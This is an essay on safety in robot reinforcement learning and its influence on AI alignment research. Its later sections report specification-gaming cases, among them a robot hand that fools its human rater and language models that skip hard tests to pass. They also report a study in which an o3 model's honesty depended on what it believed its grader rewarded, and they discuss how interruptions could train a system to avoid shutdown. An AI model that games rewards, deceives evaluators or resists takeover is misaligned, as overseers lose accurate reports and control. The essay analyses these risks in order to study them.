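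Human pilots can also break the machine. Abbeel and Ng (2005) describe the first crash of their helicopter project in a footnote to *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*. A human pilot was collecting data by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, which strained the rotor head until it broke apart in mid-air. This may be the $10,000 crash that Abbeel mentioned in the magazine profile, which gave no cause.

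Booms and tethers prevent some falls. A boom kept the walking robot Leo from falling sideways, but as a result Leo never learned to balance in that direction. A power cable also means the robot doesn't have to carry a battery, though the cable can get tangled, as the Open Ant's did.

Limits on motor force protect the gears and anything the robot might hit, but a robot sometimes needs a lot of force to avoid damage. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues trained a controller to return a simulated four-legged robot to a standing position. A heavy penalty on large commands limited how hard the controller could correct a loss of balance, and the robot often fell.

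Engineers can also keep the controller simple and change it only slightly between trials. Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping in Practice*, did both when they taught a single robot leg to hop along on a boom. The leg had one motor, at the hip, and the controller swung it back and forth:

hip angle = θ₀ + θ₁ sin(ωt).

The program could adjust only the centre of the swing, θ₀, and its size, θ₁, so the researchers could map the reward over the whole range of settings. The drawback was that the leg repeated the same swing whatever happened and couldn't react to a stumble. The researchers fixed the frequency at 9 Hz as a compromise, because faster swings scored better but also failed more violently.

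The reward was the leg's average speed, or zero if the leg did something potentially damaging, such as landing on its ankle. On the map, the best settings lay close to a sharp drop in reward, and a leg that swung slightly too far could crash hard. The program therefore varied the angles by only 0.5 to 2 degrees to find out which way to adjust the controller. Such small variations are safer near the drop, but measurement noise can hide their effect where the reward hardly changes.

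### A hopping robot with training wheels

The hopping experiment was mainly meant to test "training wheels", temporary changes to a robot's body that make a task easier to learn. Randløv had tried the idea in simulation. Heim and colleagues made the leg lighter by removing some or all of a weight that stood in for its battery and electronics.

| Weight of the robot | Share of settings that earned any reward |
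|---|---|
| 415 g | 46% |
| 505 g | 25% |
| 600 g (full weight) | 20% |

If a setting and all its neighbours receive no reward, the program has no basis for choosing which way to adjust the setting. If it tries three random starting points, the chance that all three are useless is 51% at full weight and 16% at the lightest weight.

The best setting for the lightest leg only just earned a reward at full weight, so a program that switched directly from one weight to the other could easily have failed to find better settings. Heim and colleagues therefore had the program learn at a middle weight before moving to full weight. Learning at all three weights typically took about ten minutes, and the fastest leg reached 0.35 m/s. When the program instead began at full weight with a useless setting, it kept trying new settings without improving.

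The researchers chose those useless starting points deliberately and don't report how many attempts succeeded, so the map is better evidence than the learning runs. The map also shows that the sharp drop was about as close to the best settings when the leg was lighter. The training wheels clearly helped the robot find a reward, but there is much less evidence that they protected it from damage. To make the map, the researchers had to try settings they expected to fail.

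### Learning from someone else's driving

A robot can avoid its clumsiest period of learning if another controller drives it at first. This worked for Smart and Kaelbling's corridor robot because Q-learning can estimate the value of the best action even from a recording of actions that the other controller chose.

Smart and Kaelbling also guarded against wild estimates of an action's value. In situations unlike any in its data, their learning program replaced its usual formula with a weighted average of recorded values, which can't fall outside the range of those values. The Berkeley helicopter's simulated penalty for leaving the recorded data had a similar purpose. But the first phase protects the robot only until the learned controller takes over. If a program drove the robot in that phase, it could keep running in the background and suggest actions.

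Abbeel and Ng proved that, under certain conditions, demonstrations can replace all deliberate exploration. Their theorem covers a procedure like the one behind the Stanford aerobatics. The procedure alternates between fitting a model and testing the best controller for that model on the real machine. It stops when the controller's average return over several real trials is no more than a chosen margin, α/2, below the demonstrator's.

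By the theorem, enough demonstrations and test runs give a probability of at least 1 − δ that the final controller's expected return is at most α below the teacher's. The number of rounds grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The proof uses a limit on how wrong a model can be about a controller's return:

|real return − predicted return| ≤ H²εR + ηHR.

Here H is the number of steps and R is the largest reward for one step. The model's predictions are off by at most ε in a set of well-modelled situations, and η is the chance that the controller leaves that set during a trial. With H = 100, R = 1, ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, the two returns differ by at most 1.1 points.

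The demonstrations make the model accurate in the situations the teacher usually visits, so it predicts the teacher's return correctly. In the model, the new controller must do about as well as the teacher or better, because the program could have chosen to act like the teacher. If the controller does much worse on the real machine, it must have visited badly modelled situations, and the recordings of those visits improve the model. Abbeel and Ng show that this can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate enough.

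The proof covers machines with a finite number of states, and machines whose next state is a linear function of the commands and known features of the current state, plus noise. Even a poor teacher's demonstrations are enough if they visit the states that a good controller needs to visit.

However, the theorem limits only the number of failed rounds, and a single failed round could destroy a helicopter. The argument that the method is safer in practice rests on Abbeel and Ng's experience. They had flown dozens of controllers designed to perform well, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot did before the crash. This makes damage from such jerking seem less likely, but a controller can also crash a helicopter while flying it smoothly.

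### Limiting where the robot can go

Another approach is to give the learning program only safe choices. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the program switch among several controllers that an engineer designed in advance. Switching can be unsafe even if each controller is safe by itself. In an invented example, controller A removes any sideways error but turns each metre of height error into 2 m of sideways error, so running it twice in a row removes both errors. Controller B does the same with height and sideways exchanged, so it is also safe alone. But if the program alternates between them, starting with A, a height error of 1 m becomes a sideways error of 2 m, then a height error of 4 m, then a sideways error of 8 m.

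When a program chooses among several controllers, engineers can guarantee that the machine reaches its target by designing every controller to reduce a Lyapunov function, a quantity such as energy or distance from the target. Suppose each controller lowers it by at least 1 unit per step until the machine reaches the target. A machine that starts at 50 units then arrives within 50 steps, even if the program picks controllers at random. The program can use reinforcement learning to find the quickest or most efficient way there.

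Perkins and Barto's guarantee holds for almost any learning algorithm, even while it explores. But the engineer must know the machine well enough to find a suitable quantity, and an error in that knowledge could invalidate the guarantee. Perkins and Barto designed controllers for four control problems and tested them in simulation.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead limits the robot to ways of exploring that leave it a sufficiently high chance of being able to return from wherever it goes. Many guarantees for exploration assume that a machine can always get from any state to any other, but Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

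A Mars rover might be able to slide down a crater wall but not climb back up. A program that rewards the rover for seeing new ground would send it down, but a requirement that the rover be able to return would keep it at the top unless another way out was likely. Moldovan and Abbeel report that their method, which includes this requirement, explored better than classical methods in experiments that included Martian terrain. The method can still miss the most informative safe route because it searches only some of the safe routes.

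Gradual wear is harder to fit into this scheme. Leo could stand up after a fall, but every fall and every step damaged its gears a little. If the program includes wear in the robot's state, the robot can never fully return to an earlier state, so the scheme would rule out all movement. If the program leaves wear out, it may permit thousands of falls.

Later methods reduced the computation. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a program that starts from states known to be safe and gradually adds others as its estimates improve. Its test also had a rover explore an unknown map. But Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that these early methods don't scale well to problems with continuous states and actions, which include most robotics problems.

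Vignola and colleagues' method draws several plausible models from the data and accepts a controller only if its expected safety cost stays below a limit in every model. Good results in some models therefore can't make up for a crash in another, as they can with Bagnell and Schneider's averaging. Vignola and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real robot. It needs at least one controller known to be safe from the start, and they argue that nobody can certify a controller as safe without some prior knowledge. The formal guarantee can require a very large number of models, although far fewer were enough in practice.

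### A second controller for emergencies

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two controllers, one to do the task and one to recover when an accident seems likely. A separate program estimates the risk of each action the task controller proposes, giving less weight to accidents further in the future. When the risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery controller chooses the action instead.

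On the physical robot, the researchers multiplied the risk by 0.55 for every step of delay and set the threshold at 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.55⁵, or 0.0503, which is just high enough to trigger the recovery controller. At six steps the risk is 0.028, so the task controller would stay in control. A higher multiplier would give earlier warnings but also flag more safe states as dangerous.

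The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive and delicate arms. The arm had to use images from an overhead camera to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Before training, the researchers repeatedly steered it towards the nearest obstacle to provide examples of collisions. Of the 6,000 recorded steps, 649 included a violation. The method therefore moved many collisions to an earlier stage, where people could supervise them, rather than eliminating them.

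The researchers ran each method three times on the physical robot and scored it as (successes + 1) / (violations + 1). Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method. This score can hide large differences in damage, which matter when the arm is delicate. For example, 9 successes with 1 collision and 99 successes with 19 collisions both score 5.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which part of the system had failed. On the physical robot, none of the violations happened while the recovery controller was active, so the program had failed to detect the danger. In a simulated task where an arm had to remove one block without toppling the others, more than 95% of violations happened while it was active, so the program had usually detected the danger, but too late or without being able to prevent it. An engineer would need a better risk estimate in the first case, and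 probably an earlier warning or a better recovery controller in the second.

### When the recovery controller is weak

The task controller can learn incorrectly from a rescue. Suppose the robot leans too far, the recovery controller pulls it upright, and the robot then earns a high reward. The recovery controller's actions helped earn that reward, but an ordinary program would attribute them to the task controller. Recovery RL instead records the action that the task controller proposed, as if the robot had carried it out.

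Daneshmand and colleagues use a different rule in SafeExplorer. The direction in which the program adjusts the controller's parameters is

∇J = E[return × Σ ∇log π(a|s)],

where the sum includes only the steps when the task controller was in charge. The return includes everything that happened, so a lean that leads to a failed rescue still counts against the task controller. The program also teaches it to copy the recovery controller's actions, but only from rescues that worked.

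They compared the method with PPO, a common policy-search algorithm, on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane; the four-legged Ant; and the Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The last column also includes falls during the recovery controller's training.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction with recovery training |
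|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column implies that the Ant fell about 18,000 times while the recovery controller was learning. Anyone who already has a good recovery controller, or can reuse one for many tasks, gets most of the benefit shown in the fourth column. For a single task learned from scratch, the last column is the fairer comparison.

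The Ant's recovery controller rescued the robot in only 70 to 91% of cases, compared with 97 to 100% for the other two robots. When Daneshmand and colleagues built Recovery RL's rule into PPO and gave it the same recovery controller, the Ant fell about 52,000 times, more than with no recovery controller. They attribute this to a cycle in which the robot keeps entering dangerous states, the rescue keeps failing, and the task controller never learns to avoid those states. The original Recovery RL uses a different learning algorithm, so it might not do as badly.

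SafeExplorer broke the cycle mainly by ignoring failed rescues when it copied actions. It reached the researchers' performance target for the Ant in all ten runs, while versions without this filter reached it in at most two. But the filter couldn't compensate for very poor recovery controllers. On Walker2D, another simulated walker, they led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO and kept the robot from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before relying on it.

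### NASA's neural-network F-15

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the flight controls in flight. This was adaptive control, in which the network changed its settings to reduce the difference between the aircraft's actual response to the pilot and the response the engineers wanted. It wasn't reinforcement learning, because the network had no reward to maximise and didn't explore. The safeguards are still relevant because the engineers couldn't know in advance exactly what the network would learn.

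Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, describes the neural network flight controller as a "limited authority system". The network ran on a separate computer, and the main control laws ran on a system with four redundant channels. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the engineers capped the network's weights and made it ignore small errors so that it wouldn't adapt constantly. The pilot had three ways to switch the network off.

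The engineers were most worried that a fault would make the network push a control surface rapidly in one direction and hold it there. Their first safeguard switched back to the conventional control laws when the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as acceleration. Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that when they simulated such a fault, the safeguard triggered at 6g as designed, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5g.

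They then added a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It sets a window of permitted commands that slowly follows the network's commands. Within the window, commands can change as fast as necessary. A command that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it down and stops the network's learning. If the command stays at the edge for a fraction of a second, the conventional control laws take over. In the same simulated fault, the aircraft peaked at about 2.3g.

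One drawback of the limiter was that the pilot couldn't pull the stick back faster than the window moved. In a few simulations of severe failures, the limiter also switched the network off almost as soon as it engaged, although Larson and colleagues found that a human pilot's smoother inputs avoided the problem.

In flight, the team first tested the controller without the network, then with the network and an undamaged aircraft, and finally with simulated damage. They started with mild damage and made it gradually worse. One kind of simulated damage reduced the aircraft's stability, and the other froze one side of its horizontal tail. During formation flying, the pilots stayed further than usual from the other aircraft in case the system disengaged unexpectedly. Every switch between the network and the conventional controls went smoothly.

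Because the damage was simulated, switching everything off gave the pilot an undamaged aircraft, which it would not do if the tail had really jammed.

The two test pilots disagreed about how much the network helped. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), Pilot A's rating for bringing the gunsight onto a turning target with the tail frozen improved from 5 to 3 with the network on. In formation flight with the same failure, Pilot B rated precise sideways control at 7 with the network on, because aggressive height corrections made the aircraft oscillate sideways. Bomben and colleagues therefore have better evidence that they could test the network safely than that it made a damaged aircraft easier to fly.

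### How much the hardware trials can show

Three runs per method, as in the surgical-robot trial, can reveal a large difference but can't measure it precisely. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would still beat all three runs of the second by luck once in 20 times. The hopping experiment used one leg, and the F-15 tests relied on two pilots' opinions.

Serious accidents should be rare, which makes them hard to study on hardware. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard lets through fewer than one accident in 1,000 trials, a team would need about 3,000 trials without an accident. At ten minutes each, the trials would take three weeks of continuous testing, not counting repairs.

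Simulators let researchers run tens of thousands of falls, which allowed Daneshmand and colleagues to show that a weak recovery controller may be worse than none. This finding probably applies to real robots too, because it depends on failed rescues and not on details of the simulated physics. The size of the reductions is less likely to carry over, because a fall in their simulations ended the attempt and the next one began with an undamaged robot, whereas Leo's gears could break after a few minutes of learning to walk.

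## What AI alignment research took from robot learning

AI alignment researchers took several methods from robot learning, including ways of inferring a goal from a person's demonstrations or ratings, but they used very few of its failures as examples. Most of the famous examples in alignment research come from video games and simulators, and the usual collections omit the best-documented cases of robots exploiting their rewards.

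A resemblance between a robot and a language model doesn't show that one field learned from the other, because two groups of engineers can make the same mistake independently. Citations and shared authors are better evidence, although researchers sometimes cite work that didn't influence them.

### The sources of an early research agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning, with a fictional office-cleaning robot as the main example. Three of them match failures that robotics researchers already knew. In reward exploitation, which the paper calls reward hacking, the robot might close its eyes so that it sees no mess. While exploring, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. After a distribution shift, it might clean an office with harsh chemicals that had worked well in a factory.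 The other two problems are side effects, such as knocking over a vase on the way to the mess, and oversight, which means training a machine when it is impractical to evaluate its work carefully and often.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) doesn't include simulation bias among its five problems. It mentions programs that exploit glitches in video games and notes that a simulator can't capture every situation perfectly. But it recommends simulators mainly as a safe place to explore, and doesn't discuss how a search for a robot controller can favour controllers that exploit the simulator's errors.

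The 170 references in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, include a fair amount of robot learning. The paper's discussion of exploration cites Abbeel and Ng's proof that demonstrations can replace deliberate exploration. It also cites DAgger, and Moldovan and Abbeel's method for keeping a rover able to return. The paper gives the hypothetical example of robot helicopters, which may run into the ground or damage property, and suggests that a team could program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too low. It cites none of the papers on the Berkeley or Stanford flights and doesn't mention the crash that Abbeel and Ng described in a footnote.

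In one of Amodei and colleagues' proposals for the oversight problem, a program learns to predict a person's evaluations. They cite Daniel and colleagues' experiment, in which a physical robot hand learned from people's ratings, as a version of this.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, gives only one example of reward hacking on physical hardware, a circuit evolved by Bird and Layzell. They were searching for a circuit that would produce a regular signal, but evolution produced a radio that picked up emissions from a nearby computer. A simulator would probably never have revealed this solution, since few engineers would think to include a nearby computer in the simulation. The paper doesn't cite Kober and colleagues' account of the ball-in-a-cup exploit, published three years earlier, and it describes earlier work on reward hacking as mostly theoretical.

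"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a cleaning robot whose reward depends on what it can see and not on whether the office is clean, so it closes its eyes. The walking robot Leo made the same kind of error and would have been an even better example. With a broken toe sensor, its leg earned the full reward by pressing its heel against its own torso. Schuitema described this in a footnote, so Amodei and colleagues may well never have come across it.

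Some ideas may also have passed from alignment research to robot learning. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a robot should explore only where a trusted controller could recover from the consequences. In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues tested a recovery controller on a surgical robot. The two ideas are very similar, but Moldovan and Abbeel had already used a related one in 2012, so the dates don't show who influenced whom.

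### Counting the famous examples

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures for stories of results that surprised them. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They connect the stories about badly designed scores with AI safety, but every story in that group comes from software or simulation. In one, simulated creatures could earn a high score for speed by growing tall and falling over. In another, a program that was supposed to repair a faulty sorting routine made it return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list is never out of order.

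Only two of the stories clearly involve evolved controllers on physical robots, and Lehman and colleagues present both as clever solutions. Watson and Ficici's two-wheeled robots had to drive towards a light. Some reached it in reverse, and others by spinning in loops. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at higher speeds than the solution the researchers had expected and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

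In the other experiment, Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that could signal with a blue light when they found food. Some lit up and then drove behind the food, which hid the light from their competitors. Mitri and colleagues used both real and simulated robots, and Lehman and colleagues don't specify whether the robots that did this were real or simulated.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, began her list of examples in the same year. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced it, she limits the list to behaviour that is clearly a hack and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later copy of the list, runs to 62 entries, the newest from 2021. They divide as follows:

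| Where the behaviour occurred | Entries |
|---|---|
| Simulations, games and other software | 55 |
| Physical robots | 2 |
| Physical circuits | 2 |
| Robots that may have been physical or simulated | 3 |

Even if all three unclear cases involved physical robots, the total would be five, or 8% of the list. One of them is a soccer robot that vibrated against the ball because its designers had rewarded it for touching the ball. Another is a robot arm that learned to force open its deliberately disabled gripper by striking a box in just the right way.

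*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes the remaining case in which it is unclear whether the robot was physical or simulated. An arm had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward came from a neural network trained to tell pictures of success from pictures of failure. The arm found a peculiar position unlike any of the pictures of failure, and the network gave it a success probability of 1.0, although the object wasn't on the marker. The video's filename refers to the PR2, a two-armed research robot, but researchers also use the PR2 in simulation.

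The two entries that definitely involve physical robots are the Roomba that drove backwards and the Lego line follower. According to its entry, the line follower could turn left, turn right or go forward, and it earned its reward for staying on the track. Instead of following the track around a curve, it reversed along a straight section by alternating left and right turns. Presumably each turn moved it slightly backwards. The entry credits Peter Vamplew, who ran the experiment, as its source. That credit makes the case considerably stronger than the different results on his two tasks would alone. Vamplew later wrote about AI alignment, so at least one researcher brought an example from his own robot into the field.

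Neither ball-in-a-cup nor Leo's leg is on the list. Of the 62 entries, 14 rely on Lehman and colleagues, so the two collections together contain fewer independent examples than it might seem.

Physical robots may exploit their rewards more often than the small number of physical cases suggests. Simulated attempts are much cheaper, so researchers run far more of them. Designers may also look harder for loopholes before they risk an expensive machine, as Ng and colleagues did with the Berkeley helicopter. The definition of exploitation also excludes most hardware failures, because a robot that breaks its gears while exploring hasn't exploited its reward.

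### The Lego block and the robot hand

Two of the best-known examples took place in simulation, though they look like experiments with real robots. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues used both to explain the problem to a wider audience in the DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (2020).

In the first example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. If both blocks are 3 cm tall, ignoring the studs, that face is 3 cm above the table whether the red block sits on the blue one or lies upside down on the table. Both positions earn the same reward, and flipping the block is much easier than stacking it, so the arm learned to flip it.

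Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more complete description of the task, which would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They point out that a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

In the other example, a robot hand was trained to grasp a ball, with rewards based on the judgements of a person watching through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The person gave these movements better ratings, so training made them more common. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes this as an attempt "to trick the human evaluator", though the program needed no information about the evaluator. A physical hand with a single camera could learn the same thing.

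Krakovna and colleagues also discuss a boat-racing game in which the program earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat went in circles to hit the same blocks repeatedly, much like the simulated bicycle that earned points for approaching its goal. They explain that extra rewards can change the best behaviour if they aren't based on a potential function. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, so here alignment researchers did adopt existing theory.

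Many of the examples depend on simulator bugs. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such examples are relevant to the real world because the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption about the simulator, and designers make false assumptions about real systems too. For example, a designer might wrongly assume that traffic routing software is secure, and a program that manages traffic might discover the flaw.

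The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves out how long an exploit can keep working. Lupu and colleagues' Ant slid across the floor in simulation, but the trick didn't work on the real robot because the real floor didn't have the simulator's fault. Engineers often see the damage from simulation bias as soon as they try the controller. A program that finds a flaw in the real routing software, however, can go on using it and may keep getting a high score.

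### From demonstrations to human preferences

The clearest thing alignment research took from robot learning is a set of methods for working out what people want. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The basic difficulty is that many reward functions can explain the same demonstration. A helicopter pilot who hovers smoothly may care about staying in one place, saving fuel or protecting the rotor. A reward of zero for everything also fits perfectly, because every way of flying then scores equally well. A program therefore needs another rule for choosing among the possible rewards.

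Abbeel, Coates and Ng applied the method to the Stanford helicopter but ended up adjusting the weights by hand. Abbeel continued this work with Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, and in 2016 they used deep neural networks to learn the cost function. Amodei and colleagues cite both the 2016 paper and the one by Ng and Russell, so the connection between the helicopter work and alignment research is well documented.

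The helicopter researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to avoid choosing 24 reward weights by trial and error. Amodei and colleagues suggest using it for a different purpose, to set the reward before training so that the machine can't influence it. They acknowledge that a reward fixed in this way can't improve if it turns out to be wrong.

Alignment researchers also discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals. They have used it to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. This question did not arise with the Stanford helicopters, because the safety pilot could always take over.

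Demonstrations are of little use when nobody can perform the task well. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method that asks people only to compare two short clips of a program's behaviour and choose the better one. The program learns a reward that predicts these choices. If it gives clip A a total reward of R_A and clip B a total of R_B, it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

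P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)].

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes a way to train a controller from people's choices between pairs of short video clips of its behavior. A program estimates the reward at each step of a clip and adds up the estimates. If clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1, the program predicts a chance of about 73% that the person will prefer A. If the person chooses B, the program lowers its reward for clips like A and raises it for clips like B, then trains the controller on the updated reward. In one experiment from this work, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

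Daniel and colleagues had used a similar arrangement in 2014, though their raters gave each grasp a number instead of comparing pairs. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which cites their experiment, and the paper's discussion of oversight draws heavily on an essay from his blog. He therefore almost certainly knew about the grasping robot before 2017. But *Concrete Problems* cites it as one version of the idea, so he may have got the idea elsewhere.

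Researchers also brought learned rewards back to physical robots. After the arm in Singh's example earned high scores without finishing its task, Singh and his colleagues changed how they trained the neural network that scored it. In each round, they labeled images from the latest controller as failures and the user's pictures of the finished task as successes. If the arm found a peculiar position that earned a high score, images of that position joined the failures in the next round, and the network lowered its score. Training continued until the network could no longer distinguish the robot's images from the user's.

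This method resembles DAgger and the way Ross and Bagnell fitted a helicopter model, since all three collect new data wherever the latest controller goes. Singh traces the method to inverse reinforcement learning and to the work of Finn, Levine and Abbeel. The original version needed thousands of pictures of success, while a later one needed about 80, plus a person's answers to 25 to 75 queries in which the robot displayed an image and asked whether it showed success.

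With this version, physical robots learned in one to four hours to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book into a shelf and drape a cloth over a box. For the cloth, the researchers also tried a hand-written reward based on the distance between the gripper and its goal. This failed because the gripper moved straight to the goal, and no straight movement could drape the cloth.

### Limits on how far a controller can change

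Robotics researchers often limit how much an update may change a controller, partly because a sudden change can damage the machine. Daniel and colleagues' search, for example, stayed close to earlier controllers. Engineers who train language models commonly use a similar limit. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the model departs from the one they started with:

total = r − βD.

Here r is the score for a piece of text, D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Luo and colleagues' formula for the drawer-opening robot describes the ideal result of the same kind of training.

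A programming error by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 shows that this limit can keep a model's text readable but can't correct a wrong reward. According to their account, quoted in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward for a language model. Reversing the whole formula would have given −r + βD, which rewards the model for moving away from ordinary language, and the model would soon have produced nonsense. But the same error also switched the sign of the penalty back, which made the total −r − βD. The model therefore stayed close to ordinary language while training favoured the text that people would like least, and it produced text that was readable but obscene.

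The penalty kept the language fluent, but it couldn't correct a reward that favored the wrong behavior. Similarly, a robot controller that stays close to a person's demonstration is less likely to shake the robot's gears apart, but it can still learn to open the wrong drawer.

It is harder to establish how this technique moved between the fields. PPO, the algorithm that Daneshmand and colleagues used with simulated walking robots, also became a common way to train language models, so the two fields share tools. But this doesn't show that broken robots were the reason for limiting the size of updates. Large updates can also ruin a controller in a video game, so researchers who had never seen a robot break would have had good reason to prevent them.

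### Reward exploitation in language models

Language models exploit their rewards too. A model rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests can learn to mark the difficult tests to be skipped. As with the Lego block, the reward rises even though the task isn't done.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied a broader tendency that they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader (which may be a program that scores its answers) rewards. The researchers wanted to measure this tendency by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

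Models can discount claims in their instructions, so instead of telling the model what the grader rewarded, the researchers trained it on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treated the claim as true. A single false belief wouldn't have been enough, because the model's behavior could have had other explanations. If the documents describe a grader that rewards a certain programming style and the model then uses that style, it may have inferred that users like the style too, or it may just have seen the style mentioned many times.

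Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model. The documents for one copy describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing certain loops) and a developer that prefers ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy reverse these preferences. They then measured how much more often the first copy used list comprehensions than the second. The table illustrates this with three invented models.

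| Invented model | Comprehensions when the grader rewards them | Comprehensions when the developer prefers them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows the developer | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Likes comprehensions anyway | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the researchers tested conflicts between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the versions differed comparatively little. The training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

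The effect also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while the early version's depended on this much less.

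To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards. The model scored 86 points on the list-comprehension test, compared with 33 for its ordinary version. A second model, which had learned to exploit its rewards less thoroughly, showed a much smaller increase. These results make it more likely that the test measures what it is supposed to, though the o3 results still come from a single training run.

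Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from the AI company Anthropic. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. This is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the o3 experiment, because a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

Reward exploitation therefore carried over from robots to language models, in the sense that both fail in this way. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that the problem would become more important as algorithms improved, because a better search can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. The o3 results fit this argument, although they measure how much the model tends to follow the grader, not how many loopholes it finds.

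### Testing, outside review and human takeover

The Berkeley researchers could check their helicopter model against recorded flights. A company that wants to show its language model won't cause a catastrophe has no comparable records, because no language model has caused one, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as what the language model can do in tests.

In early 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument and some unpublished material from the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report doesn't adequately support its claim, but it doesn't conclude that the risk is high.

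The helicopter papers had no equivalent of this review. Outside reviewers with access to the Stanford group's flight logs could have counted how often the safety pilot took over, a number missing from the papers. Some AI companies have gone further than the roboticists in allowing outside review, though METR still depends on the companies for unpublished material.

Alignment research also has a counterpart to staged testing. The F-15 team flew with the neural network switched off before they switched it on, and simulated mild damage before severe damage. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing language models for reward-seeking at several points during training instead of waiting until the end. Neither they nor Amodei and colleagues present staged testing as a lesson from aviation or robotics, so the similarity is best treated as a resemblance rather than evidence of influence.

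Engineers also learn different things from the stages in the two kinds of system. The F-15's neural network adapted in flight, but the engineers had capped its influence and could remove it from the system. Training changes the whole of a language model, so a version that passes a test may not behave like the version that comes out a month later.

Human takeover has carried over least well. A safety pilot watched one helicopter for about eight minutes at a time and only had to let go of a switch to take control. Amodei and colleagues warn that a learning machine may take too many risky actions for people to check, or act too fast for them to judge. They suggest that the machine could ask for help only with dangerous actions, but it would then have to recognise them. Thananjeyan and colleagues' surgical robot hit obstacles because its program failed to recognise dangerous actions.

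A human takeover can also affect what a program learns. Suppose a program earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, and a person stops it after 100. It misses the other 900 points, so training may favour behaviour that makes the person less likely to stop it. If the program instead loses a point per step, stopping early leaves it with a higher score. The Berkeley researchers closed this loophole with their penalty for simulated crashes.

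The Stanford helicopter's learned controller could not have stopped the pilot from taking over under either reward scheme, because the pilot switched control with a radio transmitter that the controller could not influence. A program with access to the computers that run it might be able to prevent a takeover, but engineers can still design the switch to be outside the program's control.

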